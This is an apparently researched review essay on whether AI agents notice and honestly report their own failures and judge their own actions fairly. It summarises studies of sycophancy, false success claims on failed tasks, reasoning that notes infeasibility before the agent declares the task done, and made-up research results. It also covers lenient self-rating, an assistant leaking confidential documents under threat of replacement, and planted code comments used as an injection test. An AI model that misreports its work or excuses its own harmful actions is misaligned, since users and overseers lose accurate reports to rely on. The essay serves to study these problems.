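Favourable reactions are the hardest to interpret. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts, each describing a personal conflict. Other Reddit users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

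The researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated the model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

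The participants discussed personal advice with models from 2025 or earlier, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. The result still matters for any reviewer that relies on users' reactions. OpenAI's search starts with a user's worsening mood, and these users had little reason to feel worse. The other person in the quarrel was absent, and the sycophantic model mentioned that person less often than the other model.

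Factory's system also records moments of "delight", and this measure of approval is also a poor guide to how much trouble an agent has caused. Sessions in which Droid hit an error and recovered scored higher on delight than sessions with no errors. Factory interprets this as a sign that users value resilience, but it also means an agent could score higher by breaking something and fixing it than by getting it right the first time.

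## Whether agents notice and report their own failures

Much of the trouble agents cause doesn't show up in users' reactions, so it would help if agents reported it themselves. The easiest way to test whether they do is with a task that has plainly failed. Researchers can compare the agent's final message with the database or file it was supposed to change, and see whether the agent admitted the failure or falsely claimed success.

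### How often a failed task ends in a claim of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 recorded conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of each company's systems with what the task required. By that measure, the agents failed 1,730 times.

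Advani classified what the agents had told customers by searching the last message of each failed conversation for two sets of phrases. The first contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "has been". The second contained admissions, hand-offs and open questions, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A message with phrases only from the first set counted as a false success, one with phrases only from the second as an honest failure, and the rest as ambiguous. A human reader checked 200 of the clear cases and agreed with the label in 91.5% of them.

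False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail conversations, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two domains. The label covers honest mistakes as well as invented results. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong order and writes "your order has been cancelled" has described its action correctly but still misled the customer.

In the telecoms conversations, only 3% of failures were false successes, and 79% were honest. The simulated customer in these conversations could also check whether the problem was fixed, and could contradict an agent that claimed to have fixed a phone that still had no signal. This may explain the difference from the other domains, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one domain where the customer can do this, and its tasks differ from those in the other domains in many ways.

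The models also differed widely. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, between 30 and 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these cases it mostly argued that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Advani's second dataset came from AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. At the end, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

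This figure is weak evidence about current agents because the models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. It also leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. The two agent designs Advani analyzed had 1,042 such runs, and counting them as failures would lower the share of false successes to about 49%.

### Why model judges miss false successes

Companies often have a second model read transcripts and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each read about 300 tau2-bench conversations under several sets of instructions. One set told the judge to verify five criteria before answering, and another told it to go through the conversation turn by turn. Advani also tested transcripts without the agent's closing message, or without anything the agent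 had said.

The highest AUROC any combination reached in separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this score when it could not see the closing message. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's list of expected actions, which is close to an answer key, but their best score was only 0.63.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Advani found that, among failed conversations, they rated those that ended in a confident claim as considerably more complete than those that ended in an admission. An agent reviewing its own transcript would see the same confident claim, which it would also have written. All five judges are old by the standards of December 2026, and in OpenAI's tests, described above, stronger judges overlooked fewer problems, so newer models may do better at this task too.

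Much simpler programs did better than the judges. They turned each conversation into counts of words and word pairs, gave less weight to those that appear in many conversations, and learned from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks absent from the training examples, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Much of their advantage may come from the labelled examples, which the judges had not seen.

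Such a classifier recognizes conversations that resemble earlier false successes, without checking whether a refund went through. It also depends on the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

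The 0.83 could be misleading in two ways. First, Advani used words in the closing message to define false success, so a classifier that reads the same message might just be detecting those words. Advani tested this by removing that message from the full conversations, and the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924 (on an easier test in which test tasks could also appear in training). Second, the telecoms conversations contain 44% of the real successes but only 15 of the 616 false successes. If the classifiers trained on all three domains together, one that only recognized telecoms conversations would score about 0.71.

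The practical benefit is also hard to compare because the published precision and recall fit test sets with very different shares of false successes, about 7% for the classifier and nearly half for the best judge. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations that the classifier rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags would be wrong. Advani puts the best judge's recall at only 13%, but when nearly half the conversations are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all conversations can catch only about a fifth of the false successes.

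The AppWorld comparison included only failed runs, so its results need a different reading. The word-count method, applied to the agents' sequence of app commands, reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would score exactly 0.5, so the 0.54 doesn't show that judges mistook failures for successes. The 0.95 shows that an agent's commands predict whether it will admit failure or claim success, but since every claim of success was false, it doesn't show that the classifier can tell false claims from true ones.

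### Whether more capable agents are less candid

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks, such as editing a presentation or changing a browser setting. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus in three roles. A gate checked whether the task was possible, a planner set milestones, and an executor did the work and declared the result. The agent solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It declared success in 64 of the failures, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one. The executor had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

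Kumar and colleagues report that the weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved only 113 tasks but declared failure 142 times. They conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work and "removed its willingness to report trouble". If that were generally true, agents would become harder to supervise as they improved.

However, the count of 142 is doubtful. The paper also reports that the weaker agent claimed success in 214 runs and reached the limit of 100 steps in 147. Together these account for all 361 runs, so none ended in any other way. Only 130 of the agent's failed runs lacked a claim of success, so at least 12 of the 142 "declared failures" must have been tasks it had solved. The step limit probably cut off most of the 142.

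The stronger agent's instructions also discouraged it from admitting failure. The executor was supposed to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible, but it was also supposed to reserve that command for unrecoverable errors and not second-guess the gate, which had already judged the task feasible. The gate wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the executor concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible but then deferred to the gate.

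The same model was much more candid when its job was to look for obstacles. As the gate, it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. AppWorld provides similar evidence that an agent's design matters. Advani set aside two other agent designs because they recorded "success" in all 2,602 of their status reports. Those designs used the same families of models as the ones that sometimes recorded "fail".

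Kumar and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that two agents differed, but it can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of the instructions, tools and counting method. Advani's results don't show a simple trend with capability either, since GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of false successes on tau2-bench and was not the weakest model there.

The study shows that an agent can note signs of trouble in its reasoning and leave them out of its report. In one failed run, the stronger agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then declared the task done. Its reasoning contained phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" in 83% of its failures (59 of 71) and 45% of its successes (131 of 290). Part of that gap exists because failed runs were longer, which gave the agent more chances to use such phrases.

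Its claims of success also became less reliable in longer runs. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, but those made after more than fifty were right only 41% of the time.

### Loud and quiet failures

A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error message, while a quiet one leaves the session looking normal. The refund agent fails loudly if the payment system returns "card expired", and quietly if the system accepts the request but pays four dollars instead of forty.

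In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools to compare loud and quiet failures. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account and a travel service. In some runs, Kraishan introduced one of four faults partway through the task. In the three loud faults, the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the quiet fault, the tool returned a believable but wrong result, such as a number 20 to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Control runs had no fault.

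The six models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3. After each fault, another model read the agent's next message and labelled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether a fault had occurred, and it agreed with a human reader on 86% of the cases both labelled.

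| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong result | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |

The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, although the faults called for different responses. The presence of an error message apparently mattered more than what had gone wrong. The agents noticed many of the quiet faults, but the 26.8% in the first row suggests that they would have raised some of those alarms anyway. These figures measure what the agent wrote immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether it mentioned the fault in its final report.

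The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the models they were paired with. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often. There were only three pairs, and the difference was clear mainly in Qwen3, so this may not hold for reasoning models in general.

Telling agents to check their results did not help either. Kraishan instructed the two Claude versions to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they had expected. They noticed 59.6% of quiet faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning did help models detect silent errors. Those models were asked to judge a single result, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the error in the middle of a task. A separate review may therefore catch errors that agents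 miss even when told to check as they work.

AppWorld fits the same pattern. Agents claimed success in 94.5% of their failures on Spotify tasks, but in 65.2% on Amazon shopping tasks. Advani attributes the difference to the Amazon tasks requiring concrete acts, such as placing an order, where failure is harder to hide. Repeated attempts to place an order were among the strongest signs that an agent would later admit failure. Agents that would falsely claim success typically ran a long series of commands that only read information, then said they had finished.

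In a small test with similar results, a single developer ran browser agents 160 times on four tasks with two models, and compared each agent's claim with the final state of the page. More than half the runs ended in a false claim of success, and none ended in an honest report of failure. But when the developer cut off the login session midway, so that the login page reappeared, one of the models reported this in 18 of 20 runs. The exact rates mean little because the test covered so few tasks.

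### Failures that the agent can see

Agents sometimes misreport even obvious failures. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 requests, each with a record of a tool failure. In one kind of case, the user wants a summary of an attachment that never arrived. The model can ask for the file again or offer general advice, but it can't honestly summarize the file. The other cases involved web pages that didn't load, code that didn't run, missing permissions and out-of-date data.

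Each model answered every request twice under each of three sets of instructions. The first only asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose what had gone wrong. The third required four labelled parts: the status of the task, the evidence for it, the limitation and the next action. People read all 3,600 answers and marked false claims of success.

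| Model | Basic instructions | Told to be transparent | Four-part answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Two of these models, Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, are from 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes Terra as a capable lower-cost version of the company's flagship model.

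The rates in the first column depend heavily on how the users phrased their requests. Only a fifth of the requests were neutral. The others pressured the model by hinting at an expected answer, stressing urgency, forcing a choice or asking it to conceal the failure. Zhu and colleagues broke down the results by type of request for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron. With basic instructions, these three models made false claims in 85% of their answers to forced-choice requests. Those answers account for about 60% of all their false claims, and most of the rest came from requests to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests.

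These three models nearly always reported a failure when it was plainly visible and nobody pushed for a particular answer. With basic instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false claims and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest. A single instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate to 3.0%, so this ranking supports Kumar and colleagues' view of capability less than it first seems to. Claude Sonnet 5 evidently could detect that the evidence was missing, and may have made false claims under pressure because its basic instructions didn't tell it to resist.

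The four-part answer nearly eliminated false claims and raised the share of answers that reviewers rated useful to 98.8%, from 74.9% under the basic instructions. An operator could easily copy this format. But every tool in the test had failed, so the study can't show whether the format would make agents doubt work that had succeeded. The format also can't help when the payment system accepts a refund and then rejects it overnight, because the refund agent would list the earlier "accepted" as its evidence.

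### Honesty in recent system cards

Developers also test their models for false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed their system card, Anthropic found dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older model's rate is so high that the test probably focused on situations where dishonesty is likely. The results therefore show a large improvement but not how often users encounter such summaries.

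Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. An agent might well judge it low-harm to tell a customer falsely that a forty-dollar refund has gone through.

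Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the company's best results so far on its automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks to its alignment tests. Such tasks are a good test of honest reporting because an agent that cannot finish has to admit it, keep trying or pretend to have finished. But the audit score combines many kinds of behaviour, so a better score doesn't show how often a model misstates its results.

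Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's account of its July models listed cases of GPT-5.6 Sol making up research results. OpenAI attributed this and other misbehaviour to eagerness to complete the task and to reading users' instructions too permissively. It advised people to supervise the model's work in long coding sessions.

Recent models seem to make fewer false claims in their developers' tests, but they still make some. The two companies use different tests, so their findings can't be used to rank the models. The findings also can't be compared directly with the 45 to 48% on tau2-bench, which is a share of failed tasks only. An agent that fails less often will mislead fewer customers, even if it is no more honest about its remaining failures.

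### Why low-grade harm is mostly quiet

These experiments suggest that agents usually notice a failure when a tool reports it, but often miss one when the result looks normal. Whether they report a failure they've noticed depends a good deal on their instructions and on what the user is pressing for. This suggests that agents will often miss low-grade harm, since most of it produces no error message.

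One reason is that people tend to fix problems that cause obvious errors. If the refund agent's messages to customers bounced, the shop's error logs would fill up within an hour and someone would investigate. A fault that lasts for months is more likely to be one that every system involved records as normal.

Agents can also miss the harm they cause because the harmful action often succeeds technically. Each time a refund agent sends an unwanted reminder, the email system correctly reports that it sent the message. The customer blocks the shop's address later, outside the session. Similarly, when the agent asks a needless question, the customer answers it and the conversation continues. To recognize either problem, the agent would have to judge whether the action was worth taking, and a tool's response rarely includes that information.

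An agent can also follow a mistaken plan perfectly. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tasks, the stronger agent edited a document exactly as it had planned, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style. The result scored 0.29 out of 1, while the same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers supplied the right content. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so neither the agent nor someone watching for signs of struggle would have had a reason to stop the first one.

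All the experiments in this section started from a known fault or a task with a checkable result. That was necessary for measuring honesty, but they provide little evidence about friction in tasks that succeed. The refund agent could pass every test and still annoy thousands of customers with its reminders. To detect that friction, it would have to review actions that worked as intended and judge whether they were good.

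## Whether a model judges its own actions fairly

Suppose the refund agent has all the evidence in front of it, and someone asks whether a refund notice was accurate or a reminder was worth sending. Its answer is only useful if it would judge another agent's notice or reminder the same way. Researchers have found three ways in which models treat their own work differently:

- *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour one's own output over equally good output from elsewhere. The refund agent would rate its own apology above an equally good one by a clerk.
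- The *self-correction blind spot* is a tendency to leave an error alone in one's own output while correcting the same error in someone else's. The agent would correct a customer who adds $15 and $25 and gets $50, but would not correct itself.
- *Self-attribution bias* is a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as one's own. The agent would rate a refund notice as less risky just after sending it than when it reads the same notice in a new conversation.

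### Errors that models correct only for others

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. The models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer, and answered again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models could not tell which of their answers were wrong, so they often replaced correct ones.

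Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's maths accuracy rose to 97.5%. The key prevented the model from changing correct answers, which the model could not prevent by itself.

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know the right answer, or may know it and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by testing 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the reply already gave the answer as 3. The model ended its reply there, but when the wrong answer was in the user's message, it explained that the answer should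 be 2.

Tsui measures the blind spot as 1 − (share of problems solved when the error is the model's own) / (share solved when it is the user's). If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Two commercial models also had large blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

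The models were often capable of correcting the error, and adding the word "Wait" after it reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most of the example conversations used to train ordinary chat models contain no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

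Because Tsui planted the errors, the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models in normal use overlook mistakes they could have fixed. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. They often notice and fix mistakes before the user sees an answer, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to current models.

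In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed their own programs. The review improved Codex's programs but not Claude's. The paper suggests this is probably because Claude had checked its work more while writing, which may have left less for the review to find.

Some models approve much of their own faulty work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had ten models modernize old code and then say whether their version still behaved like the original. In 262 cases it did not, and the models approved 83 of these (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer errors were not better at finding them. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of its attempts and caught this every time, while another changed it in 42% and never caught it. An operator would therefore need to test the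 particular model it uses. The test should also include correct work, because a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on these 262 cases.

### When a model deserves its own preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided early evidence of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared news summaries written by themselves, by each other and by people, and favoured their own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summary from another with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better also strengthened their preference for them, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference. The judgments were unstable, though, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's choices and 89% of Llama 2's.

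A model should prefer its own answers when they are better than its rivals'. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how often this preference is justified, using questions with checkable answers and pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When their strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one of the pair. The 86% matters more for self-audit, since an audit is meant to find the cases where the agent was wrong.

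Even that 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges voted for these answers almost as often as for their own. Across 37,448 comparisons, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier, this kind of misjudgement explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some favouritism remained, and on a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers.

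An agent might approve its own false refund notice out of favouritism or confusion. The customer is equally badly off either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote the notice could reduce favouritism, while a confused judge needs more ability or more information.

Studies of newer models disagree about how much favouritism remains. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had twelve models judge work against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program passes a given test. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as a pass if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. Differences in difficulty explained only part of this gap. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly.

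Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no such favouritism on a creative task. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. All ten models then judged the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven models scored their own selections higher on average, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely told the selections apart. For each of those two judges, at least 81% of the ratings on every criterion fell on two neighbouring scores.

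### The same action in two formats

In all these comparisons, the judge's own work differs from the work it is compared with. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared three formats:

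- In the *baseline* format, the user describes the action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it.
- In the *previous-turn* format, the action appears in the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the *same-turn* format, the model takes the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one set of scenarios, an assistant was in charge of a company's email and faced the threat of being replaced. In some runs, it forwarded confidential documents to an outsider. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of this act at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it read about it in a new conversation, but at 0 when the act appeared as its own. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

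The typical effect is smaller. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, describes a test that forced models to click a phishing link. The models rated the click as 20% less risky when it was their own than when they judged it in isolation.

The study also included 200 other computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and two sets of coding tasks. In the first coding set, models wrote patches to fix problems in real software projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. In the baseline format, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that when a working patch was paired with a failing one, the working patch was rated higher about 99% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

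The AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of their own work more for failing patches than for working ones, and failing patches are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Adding a point to every rating of their own work would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged.

For the second coding set, Khullar and colleagues planted fake comments from the project's maintainers in the code, with instructions to use unsafe practices such as insecure database queries. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own.

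Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce its bias about unsafe code. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that judges were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they reasoned first. The difference may come from the tasks, since a judge can use extra reasoning to solve a maths problem again but can't determine how much risk is acceptable in the same way. The benefit may also vary by model, as Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others.

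Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model it had written the patch made little difference. In the baseline format, ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. But in Chae and colleagues' study, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled as coming from "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The two results are closer than they first appear, because the judges' average gap was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the scale, compared with about 5% for Khullar and colleagues' half a point.

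Where an action appears in the conversation seems to matter more than a statement about who took it. Tsui's results fit this explanation, because the planted errors differed only in whether they appeared in the user's message or in the model's reply. In two small models, Tsui also found internal activity that differed between the two positions. Shifting it towards the pattern for users' messages made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

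### Why tests on other agents' work can mislead

A company might test whether its agent can review itself by having it rate a labeled set of good and bad actions. Those actions will often come from people or other models. For patches, Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was weak or absent when the model had not written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the model's own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

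Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on false notices written by clerks. The agent gives most of them 3 out of 10 for accuracy, so the shop decides to hold back any notice that scores below 6. In live use, the agent gives its own false notices a 7, so they all go out. The test measured how well the agent recognizes false notices written by clerks, but not how leniently it scores notices it has just written.

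The same comparison also helps rule out the possibility that the bias arose because the baseline instructions sounded stricter. Stricter instructions would have lowered the ratings of other models' patches too. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted even though the model had not produced the actions. The safest test uses the agent's own recent work, in the format the company plans to use.

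### Review in a fresh context

Having the model review its action in a fresh context is an easy way to reduce self-attribution bias. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers reported that in the baseline format models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches, so the same model can act as the reviewer.

Developers often ask a follow-up question in the original conversation instead of starting a fresh review, because it is simpler and the provider can reuse processing already done. But a fresh review may not need much processing. *Cross-Context Review* estimates that the reviewer typically has to read about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the conversation that produced the work often exceeds 50,000.

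A reviewer that rates more fairly doesn't necessarily find more errors. In that experiment, a review in a fresh conversation did not clearly beat a single review in the original conversation. It did beat a second review in the original conversation, with an F1 of 28.6% against 21.7%, although the two reviews were also written in different languages. The second review mostly added false alarms. An operator who wants another review should therefore probably run it in a fresh conversation.

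How much background the fresh reviewer needs is less clear. Reviewers who also saw the original instructions scored 23.8%, somewhat worse than those who saw only the finished work, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The experiment used errors planted in code, documents and scripts, whereas a reviewer of the refund agent would need to see more than the final message, because nobody can tell that a question was needless without seeing that the customer had already answered it.

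### From wrong answers to mild friction

These experiments covered wrong answers, broken code, phishing and leaked documents, and most of these cases have a clear correct verdict. None had a model judge whether it had wasted someone's time. Whether a reminder is annoying depends on the customer, and reasonable people may disagree.

Pombal and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence. They had models judge answers to medical questions against human-written criteria, some of which concerned tone and communication. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than they deserved according to a panel of five models. Across the judges, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that described a fault. A checklist for friction would contain many criteria that concern communication or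 describe faults, such as "asks for information the customer has already given". However, the Claude and Llama judges excused faults in their own answers no more often than in other models' answers. The panel's verdict may also differ from what patients would say.

Other results on soft qualities are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own families. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots' replies, Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave them 3.16. Much of that gap may be general leniency, since Gemini scored all replies about 0.7 points higher than the other two judges did. Claude may have scored its own replies more leniently than others, since it rated them only 0.12 points lower than the other judges did but was about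 0.6 points stricter overall.

Khullar and colleagues' results for softer judgments are hard to interpret. They had models rate how harmful essays were, and the conversation presented some of the essays as the model's own. They write that models were more often lenient than strict towards these essays, but their ranking of average shifts lists seven of the ten models as harsher on them. The models had not written the essays, which may have weakened any bias.

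A model may also have less room to be lenient about friction. It can lower its rating of a leaked document from 10 to 0, but it might rate a needless question only 2 out of 10 even without leniency. If the shop investigates everything rated 2 or higher, however, lowering that rating by one point would be enough for the shop to miss the question.

Failing to recognize a problem could matter more than bias. In *Cross-Context Review*, the fresh reviewer and the one in the original conversation each found about half of the factual errors. Neither found more than 20% of the statements that could mislead a reader, important omissions and content unsuited to its setting. These problems are more like friction than a wrong number is. The fresh reviewer found more of the critical errors but fewer of the minor ones, 18% against 22%. Nobody tested whether these differences were due to chance.

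Removing leniency could also increase false alarms. Tang and colleagues' reviewer had no stake in the sessions it read, yet it often reported friction that the developer had shown no sign of feeling. A strict reviewer in a fresh context could likewise flag every confirmation question from the refund agent as needless.

A direct test would use sessions in which customers had said what did and did not bother them. The agent that handled each session would review it once in the original conversation and once in a new one, and would also review sessions handled by other agents. Comparing its flags with the customers' answers would show how much friction it misses because the work is its own, and how many more false alarms it raises in a new conversation.

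## What a model can know about the causes of its own behaviour

Suppose the shop's managers notice that the refund agent keeps asking customers to confirm details they have already given. They ask the agent why, and it gives a reason. Even an agent with no self-attribution bias might not know the real reason, because judging an action is a different ability from knowing what caused it.

### Introspection, rereading and self-prediction

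A model introspects when its report about itself depends on its internal state, not only on text an outsider could also read. This state consists of activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements for such a report. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through words the model has already written. Finally, the model must register something about its state before reporting it, not simply produce whatever word the state makes likely.

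An agent can correctly identify a needless question by rereading its transcript, which is easy to mistake for introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. Later experiments showed that its answer depended on the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, and that a different model reading the same text did just as well.

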